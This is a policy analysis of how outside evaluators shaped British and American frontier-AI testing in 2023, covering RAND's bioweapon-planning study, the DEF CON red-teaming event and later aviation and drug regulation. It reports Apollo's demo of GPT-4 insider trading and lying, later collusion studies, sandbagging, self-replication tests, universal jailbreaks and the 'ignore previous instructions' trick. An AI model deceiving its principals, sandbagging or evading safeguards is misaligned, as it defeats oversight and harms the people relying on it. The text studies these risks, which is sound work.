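Some of these classifications are debatable, especially RAND's, but the overall pattern is clear. Five partners worked mainly on misuse, three on loss of control, and one on societal harm. The partner working on societal harm contributed only two people, both on secondment.

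The money was even more concentrated. Trail of Bits' three contracts for cyber evaluations made up 57% of the value of known contracts that began before the summit, and Faculty's contract made up the rest. No known contract from that period was for work on societal harm.

None of the 11 specialised in the effects of AI on jobs, privacy or copyright, or in discrimination in public services, such as software that wrongly flags people from one ethnic group for benefit fraud. The closest to a specialist in discrimination was Rumman Chowdhury, whom the taskforce recruited as an individual. She had run Twitter's team on the ethics and accountability of machine learning and led a large public red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON. But the taskforce announced her only two days before the summit, and she had stepped back by February.

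The taskforce may not have meant to leave these subjects out. In September it publicly invited other organisations to offer help, and nobody outside it knows who replied.

### What came first in Britain

If evaluators had set the agenda, the government's priorities should have changed after they arrived. In fact, most of the change came earlier.

| 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | The government's white paper on AI gives extreme risks part of one sentence |
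| April | The government commits £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, not yet its chair, warns in a newspaper article about a race to "God-like AI" |
| May | Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three sign a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
| June | Sunak announces the summit and appoints Hogarth |
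| July | Trail of Bits starts the first cyber contract |
| September | The taskforce names its first six partners and puts "Frontier" in its name |
| October | A draft of the summit's statement singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The taskforce names five more partners and announces the four themes |

In its white paper, the UK government proposed a central team to monitor risks across the economy, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence and AI biosecurity risks. It proposed no tests for these risks, and stressed that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk. Even so, a Cambridge researcher called the sentence about them "encouraging" in a response published by CSER, a university centre that studies existential risk.

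The taskforce's original purpose was to help Britain develop and adopt AI safely, but by June the government's emphasis had changed. When it appointed Hogarth that month, it said safety research would be a key focus for the taskforce in the months before the summit. In September, a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament explained the taskforce's new name by referring to risks to "public safety and global security".

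The government therefore shifted its focus to extreme risks between late March and mid-June, before the taskforce had contracted or announced any outside evaluator. Trail of Bits, the first evaluator the taskforce is known to have hired, started work five weeks after Hogarth's appointment, and the subject of its work was already defined.

People who shared the evaluators' concerns may still have had influence. The Center for AI Safety helped create demand for such work in May and became a partner in September. Hogarth had made his views public before ministers chose him. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's only AI researcher, had been there since April, and Hogarth wrote that he had "materially influenced" the government's investments in AI safety. In June Matt Clifford encouraged people at an effective altruism conference in London to consider government jobs or secondments. A government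 spokesperson disputed that the movement had influenced AI policy.

Private persuasion may also have begun before any of the dates in the table. For years, researchers at CSER and similar centres had been urging governments to take extreme risks seriously. Because they were saying much the same thing in 2022, something else must explain why ministers started listening in the spring of 2023. The obvious candidate is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

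The evaluators' influence is easier to see in how the taskforce's successor interpreted the themes. In February 2024 Hogarth described tests of whether autonomous systems could replicate themselves, deceive people or create more powerful AI models. ARC Evals had studied replication, and Apollo deception. A team with different partners might have taken "loss of human control" to mean military or trading systems that act too fast for people to supervise. But *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, the 2023 paper mostly by company researchers, had already listed similar abilities, so the idea of testing for them may have come from the wider field.

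### Ministers, spies, companies and the calendar

Ministers had their own reasons to choose frontier risks. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) describes the summit as part of Sunak's effort to put Britain at the forefront of AI. Few governments had a programme on frontier risks, so Britain could lead quickly without passing a law. The subject also suited a summit because countries with very different politics could agree on it. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that agreed at Bletchley that AI "poses significant risks", but the same countries would probably not have agreed on surveillance or discrimination by the state.

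The security agencies' interests partly explain why the misuse work concentrated on hacking and biological weapons. Officials with national security posts held three of the seven seats on the advisory board, and shortly before the summit the government published a discussion paper on AI risks that drew on previously classified information. Advai, one of the partners, grew out of Ministry of Defence contracts, according to its Frontier AI Taskforce press release. The link to the security agencies has lasted, and the AI Security Institute lists Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, as its interim director. The agencies' interests don't explain the partnerships with Apollo and Redwood, because the agencies had less obvious reason to care whether a model might deceive its own developers.

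Company leaders warned governments about extreme risks, but their companies' money may have done as much to determine which risks governments tested. Anthropic had worked with both ARC Evals and Gryphon before either became a British partner. The experienced evaluators the taskforce found had learned largely from tests that AI companies had requested or allowed, so nobody had to lobby the taskforce to test the same subjects.

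Time was also a factor. A team can set a model a hacking exercise or ask it questions about viruses within weeks. But finding out whether a benefits office treats people unfairly requires the office's cooperation and records, and effects on employment can take years to appear. This explains the lack of a specialist on work fairly well, but it's less convincing for discrimination, because a small team could have checked quickly whether a model gave different answers about people from different ethnic groups.

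Judging from the British record, ministers probably chose the general direction after company leaders and researchers gave public warnings. The security agencies and the companies' earlier testing made hacking and biology the natural places to start. Evaluators probably had their greatest influence on the tests for loss of control, because few officials already had an idea of what such a test should contain.

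### Gryphon's test tubes

In the United States, the evaluator Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm, took its warning directly to the White House. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes the firm's leader, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, bringing a small black box of a dozen test tubes to a briefing with officials. The tubes held ingredients for a recipe a chatbot had given him, and they could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly.

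The demonstration was memorable, but it did not show that a novice could do the hardest part, turning the contents of the tubes into a working virus. Casagrande, unlike a novice, also had the training to tell a good answer from a bad one.

Rocco Casagrande became interested in the subject when Anthropic asked Gryphon to red-team its models, according to *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum that December. The firm had been doing such work since February. Its staff wrote several dozen questions covering each stage of making and using a biological weapon, and asked each at least ten times. The models often made mistakes, but answered almost every question accurately at least once. Older versions did much worse, which led Casagrande to warn that models able to give real help might arrive within a year.

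After Anthropic chose to focus on biology, Gryphon also helped decide which misuses the company should worry about. It brought together more than 20 biosecurity experts, who added dangers such as collapsing an ecosystem or reconstructing information removed from a sensitive scientific paper.

The White House briefing could have strengthened the biological provisions of President Biden's executive order if it took place before he signed the order on 30 October 2023. A later briefing could only have affected how agencies carried out those provisions. Casagrande did not mention the briefing in his Senate statement.

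The White House had heard similar warnings elsewhere, so it didn't depend on Gryphon for the idea. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in July that AI could soon be misused to cause large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. RAND's Jeff Alstott gave the Senate a similar warning in September, and RAND helped draft the order. Anthropic had commissioned Gryphon's study, so Amodei's warning and Casagrande's were not fully independent.

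Gryphon had a business interest in the government's concern. Six days before Biden signed the order, Rush told an American intelligence research agency in *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (2023) that government and industry recognised the firm as an expert on threats from language models. But Casagrande was open about the weakness of his evidence, telling the senators that nobody had yet run an experiment large enough to measure how much more a chatbot helps than a search engine. In a small preliminary study that RAND ran with Gryphon, teams with a chatbot planned the logistics of an attack better than teams without one, but did no better on the science.

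A month after the order, the Center for Health Security (2023) at Johns Hopkins University brought together 51 people to discuss AI and biology. They included staff from six large technology and AI companies, the White House, several federal departments, and the evaluators RAND and Gryphon. British officials joined remotely.

### Biology in the executive order

The text in the Federal Register gave biology more attention than most other dangers:

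- Until NIST published its red-teaming guidance, developers' reports to the government had to include any tests of whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the initial threshold for reporting was 10²³ training operations, a thousand times lower than for other models.
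- The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with a particular focus on biological ones.
- The Department of Energy had 270 days to plan and, as far as its budget allowed, build tools to test models for biological, nuclear and other threats.

The last two provisions directed the departments to consult outside evaluators where appropriate. This gave the evaluators a role in deciding what to do about biological risks, though they may not have put those risks on the agenda.

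Part of this agenda was much older than chatbots. The order also required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen purchases for dangerous sequences. CSET wrote that experts had recommended such screening for nearly two decades, and that the government had offered only voluntary guidance since 2010. Biosecurity specialists seem to have used the sudden interest in AI to get a measure they had long wanted.

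CSET welcomed the rule, but pointed out that it would not affect a lone attacker without federal funding. It also called AI's effect on biological risk "still unclear". CSET got nearly all its early money from Open Philanthropy, so its approval is weaker evidence than its reservations.

President Trump's second term is a rough test of whether the concern depended on Biden's advisers and their donors. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration cut a White House biosecurity team that had grown to as many as 30 people. Yet DNA screening was a key security measure in his own AI Action Plan that year, according to the Center for Health Security. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that by August 2026 the White House was trying to rebuild its defences against biological attack, and that officials increasingly feared AI could make deadly pathogens easier to create.

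An administration that had rejected Biden's approach to AI thus ended up with much the same worry. That agreement makes the concern harder to dismiss as the project of a few donors and their fellows, though the two administrations could both be overestimating the danger.

### Present and catastrophic harms

Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, argued in 2023 that talk of extinction was distracting from harms AI was already causing, such as bias. She also thought the word "frontier" favoured large companies, because if the danger lies in models that only they can build, governments have to invite them to help write the rules. Andrea Miotti of the AI safety company Conjecture took extreme risks seriously but still believed regulatory capture was happening, because he thought effective altruists had become too close to the companies.

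Fear of biological weapons could also benefit some companies commercially. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) noted that people repeatedly cited this fear as a reason for caution about open-source models, which compete with the models OpenAI and Anthropic sell. The article found insufficient evidence that chatbots increased the risk of bioterrorism. It contrasted the concern with the American debate about online bomb recipes in 1995, when homemade bombs had already killed hundreds of people.

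The executive order gives little support to the claim that the agenda protected large companies. Its reporting rules covered only models above the computing thresholds, so they applied to the largest developers and exempted most smaller rivals. The claim is more plausible for the licensing system that Senator Blumenthal had proposed. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said that people inspired by effective altruism had been warning about AI before today's leading companies existed, and that many of the foundation's grantees supported strong regulation over industry's objections.

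The best argument for prioritizing severe risks was that hardly anyone else in government was working on them. Britain already had regulators for discrimination, data protection and product safety, and under the white paper they were to deal with AI in their own fields. None of them was responsible for checking whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. The government also had to be involved because the people who knew most about biological weapons often held classified information, and companies could not be expected to evaluate their own models impartially.

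The argument is a good reason for a new team to start with severe risks, but it doesn't show that the older regulators were coping. The white paper acknowledged that some smaller regulators lacked technical expertise in AI. A regulator that couldn't examine an automated system could do little for someone the system had wrongly refused a benefit.

Some people who doubted the catastrophic scenarios still wanted the tests. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had called the idea that AI might wipe out humanity "preposterous", but he welcomed the British institute because he hoped it would bring hard data to a field "rife with wild speculations and methodologically dubious studies". A good test can show that a danger is small, if the testers are willing to publish that result and move on.

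Whether they would be willing depends partly on their outlook. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They traced how online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another and spread the community's ideas through companies, universities and government. This could plausibly explain how people who never coordinated came to recommend the same priorities. But it doesn't show that the priorities are wrong, since climate scientists and epidemiologists also train together and read the same journals.

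Matsakis (2023) found in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several of the think tanks had links to effective altruism and belonged to "the same broad ideological tradition", even though they disagreed about particular policies. She thought lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside that tradition.

AI researchers who wrote about the danger of chatbots helping people make biological weapons rarely addressed the objections of biosecurity specialists, according to Semafor. One specialist, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, had interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union. She argued that making such weapons depends on practical skills that people learn in a laboratory and that a chatbot can't teach. But Gryphon's staff also had decades of experience in biosecurity, and what they found alarmed them. Biosecurity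 specialists therefore also disagreed with each other, and a government that consulted only one side would not have known how uncertain the danger was.

It is harder to show that the new agenda took resources away from work on present harms. Before Hogarth arrived, ministers had intended the taskforce's £100 million partly to build up Britain's own AI capability, so the turn to safety mainly displaced that plan. In the United States, other sections of Biden's order dealt with civil rights and workers, mostly through reports and guidance. Both governments still planned to address present harms, but they put much more effort into testing frontier models for catastrophic risks.

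In a speech in London on the first day of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris argued for a broader view of safety. Senator Ted Cruz's letter to RAND quotes her as including threats to "individuals, communities, to our institutions, and to our most vulnerable populations". Cruz cited her words to warn about censorship, so a broad definition also carried political risk, while biological weapons were easier for both parties to oppose.

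In February 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute was planning to test AI systems in four areas, including societal impacts. Its plans covered how talking to AI systems affects people and what tasks people use them for at home and at work, but did not mention discrimination in public services. The institute's first published test results, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomy, but not societal impacts.

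## Running the tests: what the 2023 exercises found

Britain's AI Safety Institute published its first test results in May 2024. Until then, much of the public evidence about frontier models came from outsiders. ARC Evals had published its study of autonomous agents, and other groups ran three exercises in 2023 on different dangers. RAND examined whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. Three nonprofits invited the public to attack chatbots at DEF CON, the hacker conference in Las Vegas. Apollo Research built a simulated trader that broke the law and lied about it, and the British taskforce showed it to delegates at Bletchley Park.

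### RAND's 15 teams

RAND published an interim report on its biological study in October 2023. According to the abstract, which appears in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, language models could generate concerning text, but their effect on a real operation was left for future research.

RAND compared people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet to find out whether the models added anything. The results came out in January 2024, and RAND publicised them in a newsletter item, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024).

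The full report, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, sets out the procedure:

1. The researchers wrote four scenarios. Each had a different attacker, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, with its own aims and resources.
2. They formed 12 teams of three people and gave each scenario to three teams. One team could use only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, either "LLM A" or "LLM B". The researchers assigned the teams at random.
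3. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan of attack. Nobody did any laboratory work.
4. Eight experts, half of them in biology and half in security, scored the plans for biological or operational feasibility, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They then met for two days, discussed their highest and lowest scores, and scored the plans again.
5. The researchers multiplied the two feasibility scores and took the square root to get a "viability" score. This penalises a plan that is weak in either respect. A plan with scores of 3 and 3 gets 3, while one with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2.

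RAND ran three extra teams with different skills, which brought the number of participants to 45. RAND supplied 27 of them and Gryphon Scientific supplied 18, along with half of the experts who scored the plans.

| Group | Teams | Average viability score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 |
| All teams with a model | 8 | 3.30 |

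Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. The difference was not statistically significant. If the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The experts rated none of the plans as good enough to carry out.

### What 12 teams could detect

Comparing eight teams with four can reveal only a large effect, especially when the teams differ as much as these did. The four teams with LLM A, for example, scored between 2.37 and 5.11. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, but would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a change of 0.22.

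A rough calculation from the published scores gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so a half-point improvement in plans could easily have gone undetected. Even if the models had improved plans by a full point, a study of this size would have had only about an even chance of getting a significant result.

Mouton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the models available in summer 2023. The scores alone can't support a claim that strong. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote more cautiously that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also warned against treating the findings as conclusive.

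The researchers also drew on chat logs and interviews with the teams. Users of LLM A complained that it refused detailed questions, and one team gave up and used Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, which slowed them down. The logs support the view that the models gave little help, but refusals were part of the reason, and RAND did not test a model without safeguards. The study is therefore better evidence about the products of 2023 than about what the underlying models could have done for someone who removed their safeguards.

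The extra teams' results suggested that the choice of people mattered more than access to a model. Two of these teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and despite having a chatbot they came last and third from last among the 15. The third team was skilled at getting past safeguards, and its plan got the highest score, 5.24. However, its biological score came mainly from careful reading of academic papers, and its overall score may be inflated because only four experts judged the plan and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

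### Warnings to the Senate

These results fitted poorly with what people at RAND and Gryphon had told the Senate. Jeff Alstott, who directed the RAND centre responsible for the study, had warned senators in September 2023 that AI models could already help with such attacks. The study's teams were still questioning the models that month, and the final results contained no evidence of such help.

Gryphon's Rocco Casagrande was probably describing the same study when he told senators in December that chatbots had helped with logistics. Teams with a model averaged 3.38 for operational feasibility, compared with 3.06 for teams without one, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The teams with a model scored lower than the others on biology.

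RAND deserves credit for publishing a result that undercut its own director's warning. It did so at an awkward time, a month after the House Science Committee's leaders criticized research on AI safety. Mouton and colleagues cited the committee's press release when they explained why better measurements were necessary.

The RAND study gave officials a controlled comparison using models whose makers had agreed to provide secure access. It also gave them a result that anyone could discuss, because RAND used no classified information and required no security clearances. Both would have been difficult to produce inside government in 2023. A government weapons laboratory might have run a more realistic test but would have had trouble publishing it.

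RAND withheld the attack plans, the prompts that got past safeguards, and the names of the two models. It left out the names to avoid giving readers a misleading impression of any one product. As a result, officials who read that a team could "easily get around" LLM B's safeguards could not tell from the report which company to contact. The funding statement credits "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" without naming the supporters.

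### Biology after 2023

Later models have done much better on related tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, which has tested models released up to October 2025, asked people without scientific training to write instructions for a laboratory procedure in virology. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet. The 95% confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

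Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so odds 4.7 times as high don't mean a success rate 4.7 times as high. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, they would mean that about 54% of the other group did. The institute's summary doesn't give the actual percentages.

The institute also reports that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks when they can consult a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Effort might partly explain this correlation, since a determined novice would probably ask more questions and also work harder in the lab.

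RAND's participants had to plan a whole attack, whereas the institute tested one technical part of the problem, so the two studies measured different things. Still, the institute's findings give officials less reason to be reassured by the 2023 study. They are also relevant to the old objection that chatbots can't teach practical skills. Outsiders can only partly check the findings, because the institute keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret.

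### Two thousand people at DEF CON

The White House announced the DEF CON event in May 2023, when President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of leading AI companies. The nonprofits AI Village, SeedAI and Rumman Chowdhury's Humane Intelligence organised it. Scale AI built the testing platform, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*.

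The White House's science office helped to design the challenge, according to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023). The organisers drew on the office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a document about protecting people from harmful automated systems. Participants could choose from 21 tasks, such as making a chatbot reveal a hidden credit card number, invent an American law or defend forced child labour. None of the tasks involved biological weapons or autonomous replication. The event did cover discrimination and misinformation, two of the subjects to which the British programme gave least attention.

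Over two and a half days in August, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with eight models, according to the organisers' initial data in *Generative Red Team Challenge*. Those who thought they had succeeded at a task could submit the conversation for grading. They submitted 6,384, and the graders accepted 2,702.

These figures give two quite different success rates. Participants succeeded in 15.5% of all conversations, the figure in Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024), but in about 42% of the conversations they submitted. (The organisers put the second rate at 45%, perhaps because they left out submissions that nobody had graded.)

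ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates for several types of harm. The table also includes the number of conversations, taken from the organisers' data.

| What participants tried to make the chatbot do | Conversations | Success rate among submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Get a sum wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe a made-up place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
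| Invent or misstate an American law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a majority and a minority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Describe some groups of people as less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Participants succeeded in more than half of their submissions when they tried to obtain a credit card number or administrator rights on a fictitious company's network.

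Participants were trying to make the chatbots fail and submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so the percentages in the table don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter these failures. The ranking is more informative, and suggests that people could get a chatbot to state something false much more easily than they could get it to endorse something vile.

Participants tried the well-known trick of telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, but it failed all 580 times. They did better with questions that contained a false assumption. One participant asked for Florida's GDP in the year 2500 and got an answer. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm users' false beliefs.

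### Eight months and no names

The organisers published their analysis on 3 April 2024, nearly eight months after the event. By then Biden had signed his executive order, which relied heavily on red-teaming, so the detailed results could not have informed it.

The White House drew conclusions much sooner. Alan Mislove, an official in its science office, wrote on 29 August 2023 that the event had shown external red-teaming to be an effective way to find "novel AI risks", while noting that the organisers were still analysing the results. Most of the failures they eventually reported, such as wrong sums and invented facts, were already familiar to chatbot users. His claim that the approach could work on a large scale had better support, because more than 2,000 people had just taken part.

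Companies had a good deal of influence over what was released. Mislove wrote that the organisers would give them the data to improve their models, and hoped to let approved researchers see it later. Employees of Google and Cohere, two of the companies that supplied models, helped write the final report. All the partners who helped design the event, including companies, received the report in advance for review, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints parts of it. The report described its analysis as independent.

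The organisers eventually released what they called a "semi-public" dataset, but the chatbots' answers had no company labels, so a regulator could not use it to find out whose chatbot had given away the credit card number. The companies might well have refused to take part without this anonymity.

The lack of names also makes the averages hard to interpret. Some companies provided research models with little safety training, and others provided complete products with extra layers of protection. The 15.5% success rate averages across both kinds and may not describe any of the eight systems well.

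The government could not easily have staged this event alone. The nonprofits attracted many volunteers and brought in 220 students from 18 states, while the White House helped persuade competing companies to put their models on one platform. Officials learned which failures a large, varied group could find in a short time, but not how common those failures were or which company needed to fix them.

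AI Village, one of the organisers, changed its approach the following year. Its *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* describes the 2023 event as a contest to find single examples of bad behaviour. In 2024 the group asked participants to write proper reports on a model's flaws, using Inspect, testing software that the British institute had released.

### Safeguards after 2023

The DEF CON results suggested that chatbots were fairly good at resisting known tricks, but experts with more time have been much more successful than the crowd in Las Vegas. The UK AI Security Institute has found a "universal jailbreak" in every system it has tested, meaning a way past the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request.

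Getting past models' safeguards has become harder in some areas. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known trick that made one model answer forbidden questions about biology. Doing the same to a model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new method. The institute found much less progress outside biology. It also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, while companies that put more effort into safeguards had better ones.

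Public contests have also continued. Gray Swan, the AI security company, ran one with the British institute, offering $171,800 in prizes, and participants broke every model many times. Singapore's government now organises such events itself. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested AI applications for leaks of private data, a more specialised version of the credit card task.

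### The trader at Bletchley Park

The Frontier AI Taskforce hoped its demonstrations at the summit would "raise awareness of frontier AI risk and the need for coordinated action". The demonstrations were therefore partly meant to persuade, and the taskforce had good reason to choose examples that would impress ministers in ten minutes.

Apollo Research supplied the best-known example, on loss of human control. The BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* describes the set-up. Apollo gave GPT-4 the role of a trader at a fictitious investment firm. Simulated employees told it that the firm needed good results and that another company was about to announce a merger. They also told it that using this information would be illegal, and GPT-4 acknowledged that it should not do so. After another message about the firm's difficulties, it decided that doing nothing was riskier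 than insider trading and bought the shares. When asked, it denied having used inside information.

In a video about the experiment, Apollo said that the model had deceived its users "on its own, without being instructed to do so". Nobody had told it to lie, but Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, was more guarded with the BBC. He said his team had to look for a scenario that produced this behaviour, that models would not act this way in most situations, and that the lie was "more of an accident" than a plot. He thought current models could not yet deceive people in a way that mattered, but expected that later ones could.

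Estimating the risk requires knowing how often AI systems in real use end up in a situation like this one, and how often they deceive people when they do. Apollo had evidence only on the second, and only for a situation that it had found by searching for deception. It told the BBC that GPT-4 had behaved the same way consistently in repeated tests. But even if the rate in this scenario were 100%, a minister could not have worked out from it whether to expect one such lie a year from the world's AI systems or a million.

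### Rates from a later experiment

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later used the same scenario to measure how much the rate depends on the circumstances. They tested seven models with publicly available weights, varying the instructions from ethical to ruthless and applying five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to the firm's survival or a high risk of getting caught. They ran each combination 100 times, which came to 14,000 runs for agents working alone. They also tested teams of three agents, in which one gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one made the trade and reported to the manager.

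| Share of all runs | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Made the illegal trade | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Made the trade, hid the reason and kept lying under questioning | 31.0% | 62.2% |

An agent that made the trade therefore usually lied about it and stuck to the lie. When the firm's survival was at stake, teams did so in 87% of runs. Training the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, reduced the teams' rate of persistent lying from 62% to 30%.

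These figures are much more useful than a single demonstration because they show which conditions make deception more likely and that training can reduce it. But they are averages over situations the researchers chose, and the models, from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, were well behind the best models of 2026. The figures also don't measure how often such situations arise in practice.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, raises a more basic objection. He points out that Apollo's prompt supplied the role, the pressure and the goal, and that changing the instructions greatly changed how often the model made the trade. In his view, the experiment shows that GPT-4 could continue a story about a dishonest trader, but not that it had developed its own aim of deceiving anyone. He gives the example of a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to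 trade illegally and another to decide whether to admit it. The program would trade illegally and conceal it a quarter of the time without trying to mislead anybody.

This is a good argument against reading too much into Apollo's phrase "on its own". The argument matters less to a bank considering an AI trader, since the bank would also give the AI a role and a goal and put it under pressure, and would suffer the same loss whatever caused the lie. Shkolnikov accepts that deceptive behaviour can be harmful without a deceptive motive.

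### What the demonstrations achieved

In his February 2024 progress report, Hogarth wrote that the demonstrations were meant to base the summit's discussions on evidence. He credited them and the government's discussion paper on AI risks with both the agreement by nine companies to let governments test their models and Sunak's decision to turn the taskforce into a permanent institute. Sunak had announced the institute six days before the summit opened, so that decision can't have depended on what delegates saw. The demonstrations may have helped secure the testing agreement, though AI companies had already promised the taskforce access in June.

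Anyone could use GPT-4, so Apollo did not need special access for its experiment. The government lacked people who knew where to look for deception and how to build a scenario that would reveal it. Working with Apollo gave it findings to present less than five months after Hogarth was appointed chair of the taskforce. OpenAI learned less from the experiment. Hobbhahn told the BBC that he had shared the findings with the company and didn't think they had come as a surprise.

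The public learned much less about the rest of the programme. The taskforce announced its four themes before the summit, but neither that announcement nor Hogarth's later report gives the methods or results of any demonstration. Hogarth's report also contains no findings from the £1.1 million of contracts with Trail of Bits and Faculty that began before the summit. Some of that work may have been too sensitive to publish because it concerned hacking.

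The British institute has since investigated loss of control more systematically. One of its concerns is "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, hiding what it can do. The institute found that models could sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to be hard to detect, but up to late 2025 it had not caught one doing so unprompted. It also tested models on simplified versions of the steps needed for self-replication. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and still struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

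## What other regulators' use of outside experts shows

Regulators in other fields have relied on outsiders for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects. Four cases are useful to compare with AI: aircraft makers' employees who check designs for the government, scientists who advise on new medicines, agencies that rate companies' debts, and auditors who measure factory pollution.

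### Aviation and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new American airliner, and for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' own staff do part of that work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that about 1,500 Boeing employees served as "authorized representatives", who checked designs against the FAA's rules. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA was supposed to delegate low-risk work and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety.

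In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the agency had delegated 79 of 91 tasks.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA had originally kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own staff to review, but later delegated that review too. The committee's staff concluded that FAA specialists would probably have recognised the danger if they had known the details.

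Some of Boeing's representatives knew important details. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 a representative asked colleagues at Boeing whether pilots could cope with repeated activation and what a faulty sensor would do, but did not raise these concerns with the FAA. Not all of these omissions broke the FAA's rules.

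The obvious explanation is that the representatives depended on Boeing for their salaries. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about what would happen if they reported it.

The FAA had also made it harder for the representatives to speak up. It used to appoint them itself, and each had a regular contact at the agency. Under a programme the FAA established in 2005, Boeing appointed them, and Boeing managers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. This was partly meant to save the specialists' time. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers.

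The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed regulatory capture. Their evidence is detailed, but it does not show that delegation always fails. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers' employees were doing most of the certification work. Doing all of that work itself would not have solved the FAA's whole problem either, because its managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

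The FAA's clearest mistake was delegating work faster than it could check it. Once its engineers no longer understood MCAS, they could not tell that they should have reviewed it themselves.

### Medicines and the advisers who vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve new drugs, but it doesn't have to follow their advice. Many of the scientists who know most about a drug have worked for the company that makes it or for a competitor, so the FDA has members disclose their financial interests and can issue waivers to those with conflicts. When deciding on waivers in the 2000s, the FDA considered whether the interest was large enough to affect the member's integrity and whether the FDA's need for the member outweighed the conflict, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*.

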